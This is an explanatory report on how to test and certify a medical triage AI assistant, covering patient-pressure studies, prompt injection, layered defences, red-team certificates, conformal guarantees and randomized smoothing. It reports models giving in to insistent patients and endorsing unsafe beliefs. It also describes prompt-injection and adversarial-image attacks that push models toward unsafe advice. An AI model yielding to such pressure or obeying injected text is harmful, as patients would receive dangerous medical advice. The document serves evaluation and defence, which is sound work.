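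The questions were about what the studies showed, so a literal answer was arguably correct, but a pharmacist who read that mustard gas lowers blood pressure would assume the report was wrong. Mo and colleagues don't claim that a model should always overrule its documents, and an assistant that did so would ignore every new guideline that contradicted its training. A certifier could test for both faults by giving the assistant surprising but genuine guidelines, which it should follow, and impossible ones, which it should question.

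### Patients who insist

One study suggests that pressure from parents doesn't make models' replies less safe. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, put 300 questions about sick children to three open models. Half came from real patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other half in the voice of anxious parents who, for example, insist on a definite answer or say they can't afford a doctor. Each reply got a safety score out of 15. Under pressure, the average score stayed about the same for one model and rose by about a point for the other two, although the rise was statistically significant only for Mistral-7B.

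This is weak evidence. The comparison counts only 30 questions as pressured, although the paper describes 150 that way. A program scored the replies by searching for set phrases. It gave five points for telling the parent to see a doctor, three for not giving a diagnosis and two for not giving a dose. An assistant that answered every question with "See a doctor" would score 10, which was the median score of all three models. None of the 900 replies earned the points for recognising an emergency, even though a word like "urgent" was enough. This suggests either an alarming failure or a fault in the scoring.

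Zolfaghari also reports that the smaller models were safer than the largest one. But 24 requests to the largest model failed for technical reasons, and each counted as a score of zero. Without them, its average would rise from 9.7 to about 10.5, the highest of the three.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, found much more harm from pressure. They wrote 600 conversations in which a patient defends an unsafe belief over five messages, and tested 20 models on them. A physician checked the safe answer for every case. The table shows the share of replies that supported the unsafe belief, averaged over all models and four sets of instructions.

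| What the patient does | Replies that supported the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| Asks a question based on the belief | 5.9% |
| Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

At the dip in the middle, 46.3% of the replies were too vague to count as safe or unsafe, so the dip is not a recovery. The models did worst when patients with worrying symptoms resisted seeking care, and handling such patients is the triage assistant's main task. In those cases, 91% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. GPT-5.4-Mini did best overall, with 21.9% unsafe replies, but it still gave in at least once in half of its conversations. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%.

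These figures don't measure how often real patients get unsafe replies. Every simulated patient was wrong and kept pressing through the fifth message, following a script that didn't change in response to the model's replies. Joy and Farhan also left out most of the leading proprietary models, partly because of cost. But testing only the first message would have given a failure rate of about 6%.

Patients can also press for more care than they need. *SycoEval-EM* tested 19 models from 2025 and earlier as emergency doctors in 1,425 simulated encounters. Another model played patients who demanded an unnecessary brain scan, antibiotics or opioids over ten exchanges. The rate at which the doctors gave in ranged from 0% to 100% across models. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the scan in 52% of encounters, so an average over the three requests would hide this weakness.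 The five pressure tactics worked about equally well, with success rates between 35% and 39%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, but each had only 75 encounters. The study's confidence interval for that result extends to a failure rate of 4.9%.

### Deliberate attack

Someone who attacks a triage assistant will usually harm other people. He might want to sell a useless remedy, embarrass the company or see what happens. His instructions can come through the chat window, or through web pages, uploaded letters and clinical notes that the assistant may read. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports a controlled study in which prompt injection made commercial models recommend unsafe treatments in the great majority of simulated consultations.

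Tampering can also happen before the maker receives the model. Goh, Liu and colleagues warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) that a model with corrupted training data or altered parameters can do as well on standard benchmarks as a clean one. They want developers to document where a model came from and how it has been modified. The maker of the triage assistant would have to get that record from the company that rents it the foundation model.

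### Layers around the model

Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, but Goh and colleagues accept that no training can cover every attack. They recommend several independent layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system.

1. *Access.* The service checks who is writing and limits how many messages each person can send.
2. *Input.* A filter screens messages and documents before the model reads them.
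3. *Output.* A separate program checks the reply and blocks any action that is not on a permitted list.
4. *Approval.* A clinician must approve anything with serious consequences.

Goh and colleagues also apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving the system access only to the data and functions that its task requires. The assistant doesn't need to browse the web or open other patients' records, and an attacker can't misuse access that the assistant doesn't have. But the most dangerous thing the assistant can do is write "you can stay at home", and the maker can't remove that ability without removing half of the product. The output check and the clinician therefore matter more for this assistant than the list of permitted actions.

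The maker should not overestimate how much protection the layers provide together. If each of three layers stopped 90% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. But an attacker will look for a message that passes all three, and if the layers are LLMs, they may share weaknesses. The six models that Srirag and colleagues tested came from four companies, yet they agreed with one another more than with the correct urgency levels.

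A filter should also remove a suspicious document rather than attach a warning to it. When Mo and colleagues had one model flag the implausible trial reports for two small models, the small models became only slightly more doubtful and still tended to accept the evidence.

An independent team should then try to break the finished product with its layers in place, because developers naturally test for the failures they thought of, which they have already fixed. The team should keep some of its methods from the developers until the retest. *SycoEval-EM* recommends including multi-turn adversarial conversations in clinical AI certification.

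### Why a pass means less here

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the assistant gives dangerous advice in reply to message *x*. An ordinary test on randomly drawn messages estimates

average failure rate = the sum of Pr(*x*) × *F*(*x*) over all messages *x*,

where Pr(*x*) is how often patients send that message. An attacker is interested in a different quantity:

worst case = the largest *F*(*x*) among the messages that he can send.

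A bizarre message that no patient would write adds almost nothing to the average failure rate, but if it always makes the AI fail, the worst-case failure rate is 1.

Even an attacker who guesses blindly has a good chance of succeeding if he can keep trying. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of working, 2,995 attempts give him a 95% chance of at least one success. A limit of 20 messages a day would stretch the attempts over five months, but he could open more accounts or practise on the same foundation model elsewhere.

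Serious attackers see what the assistant refuses, change their approach and exchange methods with others. Suppose the maker collects 500 published attacks and its assistant resists them all. This result puts no limit on how often new attacks will succeed, because the 500 are not a random sample of future attacks. If they were, the maker could claim that fewer than 0.6% of future attacks would succeed. A filter that recognised only those 500 messages, word for word, would get the same perfect score, and an attacker who reads about the test will start with something that was not in it. A mathematical proof can cover the worst case, but only within an exactly defined set of inputs.

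A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. A single successful attack proves that the assistant is vulnerable, but an assistant that resists 500 attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

Failure rates are still useful for other kinds of misleading input. People who mistype, misremember or panic are not searching for the assistant's weaknesses, so a maker can sample their messages and state a failure rate. The sample has to resemble what real patients write and include whole conversations.

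### Refusing safe requests

The easiest way to make an assistant resist attacks is to make it refuse more. A mother whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets may ask how many are dangerous. Someone planning to harm himself could ask the same question, so a strict filter might block it. The mother then loses time she may not have, and the other person gets no help either.

Attacks are rare, so even a good filter will block mostly innocent people. Suppose ten of 100,000 users are attackers, and a filter blocks nine of them but also 2% of everyone else. It will block about 2,000 innocent users. If one user in 50 has an emergency, about 40 of those 2,000 need to go to hospital. The filter may also block people in an emergency more often than others, since a panicked message full of typing errors probably looks more like an attack than a calm one does.

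Stubbornness can also be a form of over-refusal. In both *MedPRESS* and *SycoEval-EM*, the patient who pushes back is always wrong, so an assistant that never changed its mind after a correct first answer would get a perfect score. But real patients are sometimes right. If the assistant has assumed that a woman's pain began last week and she says it began an hour ago, it should reconsider. A fair test would include patients who are right and patients who are wrong, all speaking in the same insistent tone, and count how often the assistant wrongly gives way and how often it wrongly holds out.

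Some researchers have begun to count both kinds of error. Gourabathina and colleagues report harm separately from "overburden", meaning unnecessary care, and found that a single model could have high rates of both. *SycoEval-EM* includes a scoring category for refusals that are dismissive or offer no alternative, though the two physicians who checked 95 conversations found almost none. Zolfaghari's score, by contrast, rewards sending every parent to a doctor.

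A certificate must include both the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of safe requests that the assistant refused. Both figures have to come from the same version with the same settings. Otherwise the maker could use a stricter filter for the security test than for the usefulness test, and publish excellent scores on both even though no single configuration achieved them together.

### What the certificate can say

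Makers of safes have dealt with a similar problem. No laboratory can certify that nobody will ever break into a safe, so ratings describe how it held up in a specific test. The American rating TL-15 means that a safe's door withstood skilled testers with common tools for 15 minutes of working time. It doesn't show whether the door would withstand a burglar with better tools or more time.

A certificate for the triage assistant could follow the same pattern. With invented figures, it might read:

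Between 2 and 20 November 2026, four testers with no ties to the maker spent 240 hours trying to make version 1.0 tell emergency patients to stay at home. They could send messages and upload documents, in English and Spanish, but could not see or change the maker's instructions or database. They succeeded seven times, using three methods. After the maker repaired the system, the testers spent another 80 hours on version 1.1 and succeeded once. With the same settings, version 1.1 refused 63 of 3,000 ordinary requests that it could safely have answered.

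The statement specifies the attacker, so a hospital whose staff can edit the assistant's database would see that the test didn't cover a dishonest employee. The statement also rightly makes no claim about Swahili, because a model's restraint in one language is poor evidence of its restraint in another.

The hours spent on testing let a buyer judge how hard the testers tried, since "no successful attacks" could follow a month of testing or an afternoon. The hours don't give a failure rate. If successes came at random, 80 hours without one would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the same team needs at least 27 hours per success on average. But testers learn as they go, and the next attacker may be more skilled or have a better AI model.

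The test date matters because new methods of attack spread quickly. An attack published in December could defeat the same assistant that resisted every attack tried in November. The findings should include successful attacks as well as the final result, because a product that needed repairs is more likely to have further weaknesses than one that withstood the same effort. The maker would probably prefer to print only the word "secure", so buyers should ask who attacked the product, for how long and when if those details are missing.

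## What can a statistical guarantee promise about a single answer?

When the triage assistant tells a patient to stay at home, she wants to know whether that answer is right, and she can't learn that from a failure rate for all patients. *Conformal* methods come closer. They score each answer and use the score to decide whether the assistant may release it on its own or must send it to a human, with a proven limit on how often the assistant releases a wrong answer.

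### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the assistant has three possible answers: go to the emergency department now, see a doctor today, or stay at home. The model gives each answer a probability, but the maker can't release every answer with a high probability, because models are often overconfident. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small models on exam questions. One, Qwen2.5-7B, was more than 99% confident on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right.

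*Conformal prediction* relies on a count of past cases instead of the model's stated confidence.

1. Clinicians agree on the right answer for, say, 99 past patients. These cases form the calibration set.
2. The maker gives each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. The maker sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, the assistant scores all three answers in the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold. If exactly one remains, it releases that answer. Otherwise the case goes to a nurse.

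With *n* calibration cases and a tolerated error rate *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The probability that the kept answers include the right one, called coverage, is then at least 95%. The assistant can release a wrong answer only when it has not kept the right one, so it releases wrong answers to at most 5% of patients.

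*Conformal risk control* extends the idea to other kinds of failure. The assistant attaches a doubt score to each answer and releases the answer if the score is at or below a threshold *λ*. The maker chooses the highest *λ* for which

(1 + number of failures among the *n* calibration cases) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The extra 1 is the next patient, counted in advance as a failure. With 99 cases and a 5% target, the maker can allow at most four failures, because (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. The maker may define "failure" in any way, as long as raising the threshold never removes a failure.

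### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the next case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. If someone shuffled all 100 cases, nobody could tell from their order which was the new one.

A case's breaking point is the lowest threshold at which the assistant would release a wrong answer. Cases the assistant answers correctly have none. The maker's threshold is at or above the breaking points of at most four of the 99 calibration cases. If the assistant also releases a wrong answer for the new patient, her breaking point must be among the five lowest of the 100 cases. Under exchangeability, she is equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking, so the chance of this is at most five in 100.

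The guarantee holds even with a bad model, but the assistant then has to send more cases to the nurse. Mariya tried 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of probability, and coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all of them. But at a 90% target, the kept answers averaged between 63% and 89% of all the options. A service that answered only when a single option was kept would have answered 23% of the English questions with Qwen, and 0.2% of the Arabic ones with Jais, a model built for Arabic.

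Stronger models should leave far fewer options open. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) is more encouraging, and describes conformal prediction as a generally robust way to identify medical models' overconfident answers. Still, the error rate is only half of the result, so the maker should also publish the share of cases that its rule sends to a human.

### Five per cent of what?

The 5% is a share of all patients, which is a serious problem when emergencies are rare. If one user in 50 has an emergency, an assistant that told every user to stay at home would fail only 2% of them and easily meet the target. The maker should therefore calibrate on emergencies alone, so that the 5% becomes a share of emergencies. A target of one miss in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration emergencies, because even with no misses among *n* emergencies, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate can be no lower than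 1/(*n* + 1).

The 5% is a share of all the questions put to the assistant, so the error rate among the answers it releases can be higher. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) built a program that sorts tweets in African languages as positive, negative or neutral, with a threshold meant to limit wrong automatic labels to 10% of all tweets. On Oromo, a language it had not been trained on, the program labelled only 9.3% of tweets by itself, and 34% of those labels were right, about as many as guessing would achieve. Yet the wrong labels amounted to 6% of all Oromo tweets, which is within the limit.

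The 95% in a statistical guarantee is an average over everyone who might have written in for advice, so the proof doesn't establish that any one patient's advice has a 95% chance of being right. A patient who sees "95% guaranteed" beneath the advice she receives will probably think it has that chance.

### Certifying the opening steps of a trace

The same rule can cover written reasoning. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) observe that a reasoning trace with a mistake often begins with several correct steps. Their method, CROP, certifies the opening steps and withholds the rest.

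A checking program gives each step a risk score. CROP keeps the steps before the first one that scores above a threshold and sends the rest to a person or another program for review. A trace counts as a failure if the kept steps include one that annotators marked as wrong. Raising the threshold keeps more steps, which can add failures but never remove them, so the formula for risk control applies unchanged. With 99 annotated traces and a 5% target, the maker chooses the highest threshold at which no more than four traces fail.

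In one test problem, a man spends $100 on rocks at $5 each and sells 60% of them at $7 each. The trace correctly calculated that he received $84, but then compared this with what he would have earned by selling all the rocks, and concluded that he had lost $56. CROP kept the steps up to the $84. A second model gave the right answer, $16, when given only those steps, but repeated the $56 when given the whole trace.

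All six test datasets consist of mathematics, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on medical reasoning. The average risk was close to the 5% target in every dataset, but it was much higher for some kinds of trace.

| Traces | Kept openings that contained an error |
|---|---|
| Each of the six datasets as a whole | 4.3% to 5.1% |
| Two to five steps long | 2.8% |
| Ten or more steps long | 9.7% |
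| The most complex arithmetic problems | 7.3% |
| Word problems, with a threshold calibrated on arithmetic | 14.8% |
| Only traces that contained an error somewhere | 30% to 38% |

The last row is consistent with the guarantee because only about 14% of the arithmetic and word-problem traces contained an error, so CROP could let through a third of the faulty ones and still meet its target. The share of steps it kept ranged from 97% in simple arithmetic to 22% in a dataset where nearly every trace had a mistake.

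To use CROP for triage, the maker would have to pay clinicians to mark the steps of many traces. Cheung and colleagues state that the certificate covers only agreement with those marks, not whether the steps are true or faithful. Omissions would be a particular problem. If a trace about a swollen calf never mentions a clot, every step may still be correct, and annotators who look only for false statements will pass it.

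### A certificate of agreement

A hospital that wants to keep patients' data on site may lack computers that can run the model it prefers. It can compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely, but the compressed version will sometimes reach a different decision. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) presents a method called CERTA for deciding when the compressed version may replace the original.

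They tested 11 models on 2,500 decisions based on published case reports about 2,484 patients. In each, the model had to accept or reject a piece of information supposedly drawn from the report, such as the name of a disease. If the compressed model favours one answer by a wide enough margin, its decision stands. Otherwise the case goes to the same model at full precision. They used half of the decisions to set the thresholds and the other half to test them.

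The certificate limits how often the compressed model's decisions differ from those of the full-precision model. It does not limit how often those decisions are medically wrong, and no clinician judged them. If the original model is wrong in 10% of cases and the compressed version disagrees with it in 5%, the compressed version could be wrong in 5% to 15% of cases. A hospital that read "certified to within 5%" as an error rate could therefore badly underestimate how often the model is wrong.

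With a 5% target, overall disagreement was at most 3.9% for every model. But when OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, rejected an item, it disagreed with its original 17.4% of the time. These disagreements hardly affected the average because the model rejected only about 7% of items. They could still matter to a patient, since a wrong rejection removes a correct finding.

Lazem and Teahan solved this by setting separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject". OpenBioLLM-70B made only 91 rejections in the calibration half. Even if it had agreed with its full-precision original on all 91, the upper limit on its disagreement rate would have been 7.3%, so no threshold could meet the target and every rejection had to go to the full-precision model. The share of all its decisions sent there rose from 1.9% to 7.4%. Across the 11 models, that share ranged from 1.1% to 20.2% under separate thresholds.

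Using separate thresholds took extra work, but it also protected against changes in the mix of cases. When half of the decisions were rejections, OpenBioLLM-70B's disagreement rose to 9.5% under a single threshold. With separate thresholds, no model's disagreement exceeded 3.9% at any mix tested.

Grouping cases by the assistant's decision is useful for triage because the patient can see which group she is in. The maker could try to certify that, of the people the assistant tells to stay at home, fewer than one in 1,000 have an emergency. This would be more informative to her than a figure for all users, but the maker would also need the miss rate among emergencies.

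### One calibration, many patients

The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over patients. A maker normally calibrates once and uses the same threshold for everybody, so if its calibration cases happen to be unusually easy, every later patient faces a higher risk of error.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured how coverage varied between calibrations of a program that identifies nine types of tissue in colon images. The target was 90% coverage, but when they calibrated on ten images, 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85%. With 200 images, none did.

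A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With ten cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten cases come from the easiest 85%, which has a probability of 0.85^10, or about 20%.

A calibration set of 99 is better, but the result still depends heavily on luck. If the maker allows the maximum of four failures, the true failure rate could be above 9% in one calibration out of 20, even though it averages 5% over all calibrations. To be 95% confident that its own threshold keeps the rate below 5%, the maker can allow only one failure among the 99, so the nurse will see more patients.

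Kladny and colleagues argue that guarantees about a single calibration become useful only with very large calibration sets, which hospitals often can't obtain. They are right about the rare failures that matter in triage, but they seem a little pessimistic about common errors, since 200 images were enough to remove the large shortfalls in their own experiment.

They also note that their criticism doesn't generally apply to some related methods, including "learn-then-test", which CERTA uses. For each of 50 candidate thresholds, CERTA calculates an upper limit on the disagreement rate among the decisions that the compressed model would keep. It raises each limit to account for testing 50 thresholds, then picks the most permissive threshold whose limit is within the target. The maker can then state with 90% confidence that the threshold it uses meets the target. Strictly, this confidence applies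 only to a version that chooses the candidate thresholds on separate cases. For most of the 11 models, that version sent somewhat more decisions to the full-precision model.

The correction appears worthwhile. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) cites a comparison in which thresholds chosen without a correction exceeded their risk target in about half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for learn-then-test. But the correction requires a lot of data. Even with 1,250 calibration cases and no disagreements, CERTA could not certify a rate below about 0.5%.

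### How an average hides a language

Suppose 95% of the triage assistant's cases are in English, with an error rate of 4%, and 5% are in Swahili, with an error rate of 24%. The average is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 3.8% + 1.2% = 5%.

The maker can truthfully certify an average error rate of 5%, although a Swahili speaker faces six times the risk of an English speaker. Halving the Swahili error rate would lower the average by only 0.6 percentage points, so a target for the average gives the maker little reason to try.

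Vangala and Navya measured this effect on news articles in 16 languages. A single threshold gave 90.2% coverage overall, close to the 90% target, but coverage differed widely between languages. They then set a separate threshold for each language, without retraining the program, and coverage in every language was between 89.1% and 91.0%. This made more work for people in the languages that the program handled badly.

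| Language | Coverage with a single threshold | Articles sent to a person once the language had its own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |

For Somali, the share sent to a person had been only 9.5% under the single threshold. A budget based on the overall average would therefore fund far too few Somali-speaking reviewers.

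Vangala and Navya needed only 100 to 200 labelled articles per language, but they were sorting news and tolerated an error rate of 10%. Swahili triage would need more labelled cases if it tolerated a lower error rate. The next table gives the smallest number of emergencies the maker could calibrate on, assuming that none of them fails at the chosen threshold.

| What the guarantee covers | To miss at most 5% of emergencies | To miss at most one in 1,000 |
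|---|---|---|
| An average over patients and over possible calibration sets | 19 | 999 |
| The threshold actually in use, with 95% confidence | 59 | 2,995 |
| The thresholds in use for three languages, with 95% confidence in all three | 240 | 12,279 |

A maker with only the minimum number of cases has to set a very cautious threshold, because it cannot allow a single failure. With more cases, it can release more answers under the same guarantee.

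### From groups to a single patient

The maker could further divide patients by age, pregnancy and type of emergency, and set a threshold for each group. But three languages and 20 types of emergency already make 60 groups, and with a limit of one miss in 1,000, even the weakest guarantee in the table would require 59,940 cases in total.

Dividing cases into smaller and smaller groups does not produce a guarantee for one person. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, point out that an exact guarantee for every individual case is impossible without further assumptions. A patient's message usually matches no calibration case exactly, so other cases are evidence about hers only if similar messages carry similar risks. Someone has to decide which messages count as similar.

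Conditional factuality control treats questions as similar if their estimated difficulty is similar. The model writes several answers to a question, and a checking program scores each one. The method keeps the answers that meet a threshold, which is stricter for easy questions and looser for hard ones. It aims to keep at least one correct answer.

On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, a single threshold gave only 79.9% coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups. The adaptive threshold raised this to 88.5%, still well short of the target. A simpler adaptive threshold without the conformal correction also reached 88.5%, so the improvement on these problems came from adapting to difficulty and not from the correction, which the proof depends on.

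A guarantee that one of the kept answers is right is also less useful in medicine than in a mathematics test. A set containing both "go to hospital" and "stay at home" always includes the right answer, but no patient can act on it.

### When the next case is different

An attacker breaks exchangeability because he chooses his message. The proof relies on the new case being equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, but he can rewrite his message until the assistant releases dangerous advice with a low doubt score. The 5% guarantee then no longer applies, and the failure rate for his messages depends on how often he succeeds.

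An attacker can also do harm without causing any wrong answers. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes attacks that leave coverage intact but greatly enlarge the set of kept answers. Such an attack on the triage assistant would fill the nurse's queue with doubtful cases while real patients waited.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that the guarantee can fail under ordinary social pressure to conform when the calibration used cases without such pressure. If all the patients in the calibration set described their symptoms calmly, the guarantee does not cover a patient who keeps insisting that he only has indigestion.

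The obvious remedy is to add such cases to the calibration set. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that calibrating on altered inputs makes predictions more robust to later attacks. But the threshold also becomes more cautious, so more ordinary patients have to wait for the nurse. An attacker may still use a method that the maker didn't include. The evidence on training the model itself against attacks is mixed. The same paper shows that this training can reduce the number of kept answers, while *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites work in which the number grew even for ordinary inputs.

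Exchangeability can also fail when no one applies pressure. When Vangala and Navya calibrated on one official part of a tweet collection and tested on another, coverage for Moroccan Arabic was 79.8%, even though the language had its own threshold. With a random split of the same tweets, coverage was 90%. If two parts of one collection can differ this much, a threshold calibrated in a Nairobi hospital may not be valid in rural Tanzania.

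Recalibrating on recent cases from the new setting restores the guarantee there, but each recalibration requires a full set of new labels. If one user in 50 has an emergency, finding 999 emergencies would take about 50,000 users' messages. Until clinicians have labelled those messages, the assistant would have to use a threshold that may no longer be valid or send everyone to the nurse.

### The cases that go to a human

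The conformal guarantee covers only the assistant's own failures. Suppose that out of 1,000 emergencies, the assistant wrongly tells one patient to stay at home, sends 799 to hospital and passes 200 to a nurse. If the nurse misses 2% of those 200, four more patients stay at home. The service has then missed five emergencies, but its certificate includes only the assistant's one.

The handover itself may make the nurse's decisions worse. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. If the words "the assistant was unsure" raised the nurse's miss rate from 2% to 4%, the service would miss nine emergencies instead of five, but the assistant's certified performance would not change. The maker should therefore test the assistant and the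 nurse together, and count every emergency patient who stays at home.

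## What can be proved mathematically?

Unlike a conformal guarantee, a mathematical proof still holds when an attacker chooses the input, as long as that input is in the set the proof covers. Researchers have tried to prove properties of the model itself and of the ordinary software around it, where proofs are much easier.

### Verifying the network itself

*Exact verification* treats a trained neural network as one long formula. A program called a verifier receives a set of inputs and an output that must never occur. It either proves that no input in the set produces that output or finds one that does. For a model that reads chest X-rays, the verifier might try to prove that no image within a set distance of a particular X-ray of a collapsed lung gets the label "normal".

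In a simple kind of network, each unit adds up its inputs using fixed weights and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If it were known which units output zero, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and the verifier could settle the question quickly. But each unit that might or might not output zero doubles the number of possible combinations, and 300 such units allow about 10^90.

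Clever methods rule out many patterns at once, but probably none is fast for every network. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any of a huge family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method, because even a simple network can encode such a puzzle. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then

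1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit can therefore express "*a* or *b* or *c*". Someone can combine many such units into a network that reaches a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier would also be a fast puzzle solver.

This result concerns the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units. Verifiers have improved since then, but exact verification still does not reach the scale of the largest models, according to *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* The maker of the triage assistant rents its model and can't give a verifier the weights. Even with the weights, nobody could define "every message from a person who is having a heart attack" exactly enough for a verifier.

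### Adding noise and taking a vote

*Randomized smoothing* works without examining the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019, and *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that answer questions about medical images.

1. The system adds random noise to every colour value in the image. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*.
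2. The model answers the question about the noisy image. The system repeats this many times with fresh noise.
3. The user receives the most frequent answer.
4. From a second batch of runs, the system estimates the probability *p*_A of that answer and the probability *p*_B of the runner-up.
5. It calculates the certified radius, the distance within which no change to the image can alter the majority answer:

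*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the inverse normal value, the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50% and 1.645 for 95%. With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the radius is 0.125 × (1.645 + 1.645), or 0.41.

The proof works because the noisy copies of a slightly altered image overlap heavily with those of the original. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *δ*, the probability of the top answer is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *δ*/*σ*), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. In the example, a change of 0.2 can reduce the probability from 95% to 80% at worst, and a change of 0.41 can reduce it to 50%, at which point the top answer is no longer guaranteed a majority.

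A radius of 0.41 is small. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Within the radius, the attacker could change every value by about 0.001, roughly a quarter of one of the 255 steps between black and white, or change a single value by about 105 steps. Making the whole image one step brighter, which nobody would notice, moves it by 1.5, far outside the radius.

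The certificate is also partly statistical, because the system must estimate the two probabilities from a limited number of runs. If every run gives the same answer, the certified radius at 95% confidence is 0.47 after 100 runs, 0.69 after 1,000 and 0.86 after 10,000. The system generates the noise itself, so this estimate doesn't depend on what future patients are like. But it covers only one image, and each new image needs thousands of runs of its own.

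The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the patient has to receive the majority answer and not the model's usual one. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that if a model does badly on noisy inputs, so will its smoothed version, and that the method largely applies to classification tasks. The triage assistant could hold a vote among "go now", "see a doctor today" and "stay at home", but a thousand written explanations would probably all be different. The vote in SafeMed-R1 also counts only final answers, so the certificate doesn't cover the reasoning, which could differ in every run.

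### Medical images under attack

Pramana and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and about 89,000 image-question pairs covering eight kinds of medical image, such as CT scans and photographs of skin. They trained some versions in the usual way. For the SafeMed-R1 versions, they also attacked the images during training to teach the model to answer correctly despite the changes. They tested the models against an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to an image in the direction that most worsens the model's answers.

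| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B without medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% | None reported |
| Usual medical training, with written reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% | None reported |
| SafeMed-R1, answer only | 92.8% | 82.3% | None reported |
| SafeMed-R1, with written reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% | None reported |

The usual medical training made the model more accurate but much easier to fool. A hospital that compared the models only on ordinary images would choose one whose accuracy an attacker could reduce to 25%. Writing out the reasoning lowered SafeMed-R1's accuracy by about one percentage point on ordinary images and raised it by about two under attack. Pramana and colleagues suggest that working in steps helps the model recover from misleading visual details.

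The last column is empty because the paper gives a formula for the radius and a procedure for calculating it, but no certified result for any image. It says that certified evaluation takes a lot of computation for large models, and that using it on realistic medical workloads is an open problem. At 5,000 runs per image, the 17,662 test images would require about 88 million runs. The 84.5% comes from a test against one type of attack on the images alone, and a different attack might be more effective. It is good evidence that the training helped, but no one has proved anything about these models' answers.

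### Smoothing words

A system can't add bell-curve noise to a word such as "chest", so text versions of smoothing hide, delete or replace words. Suppose a patient's message has 20 words, and in each run the assistant sees only four of them, chosen at random. If an attacker changes one word, the assistant sees that word in 20% of runs, and its input is unchanged in the other 80%. The share of runs that give the top answer can therefore fall by at most 20 percentage points, for example from 95% to 75%. With two changed words it can fall to 58%, and with three to 44%, which is less than half, so the certified radius is two words.

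The main weakness of this approach is that an assistant can't do triage very well when it sees only four words in 20. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of accuracy on film reviews with an average length of 231 words. The method deletes random words, more of them from longer texts, and certifies against any mixture of inserted, deleted and substituted words. When it deleted at least half of each review, a small language model correctly classified 94.6% of the reviews as positive or negative, but the average certified radius was only 0.34 words. Deleting at least 90% raised the radius to 2.9 words and lowered accuracy to 88.0%.

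Film reviewers repeat their opinion many times, so a tenth of a review may be enough to identify it. The symptom description "I have pressure in my chest and my jaw aches" has only ten words, so a tenth of it is one word, which might be "my" and describe no symptom.

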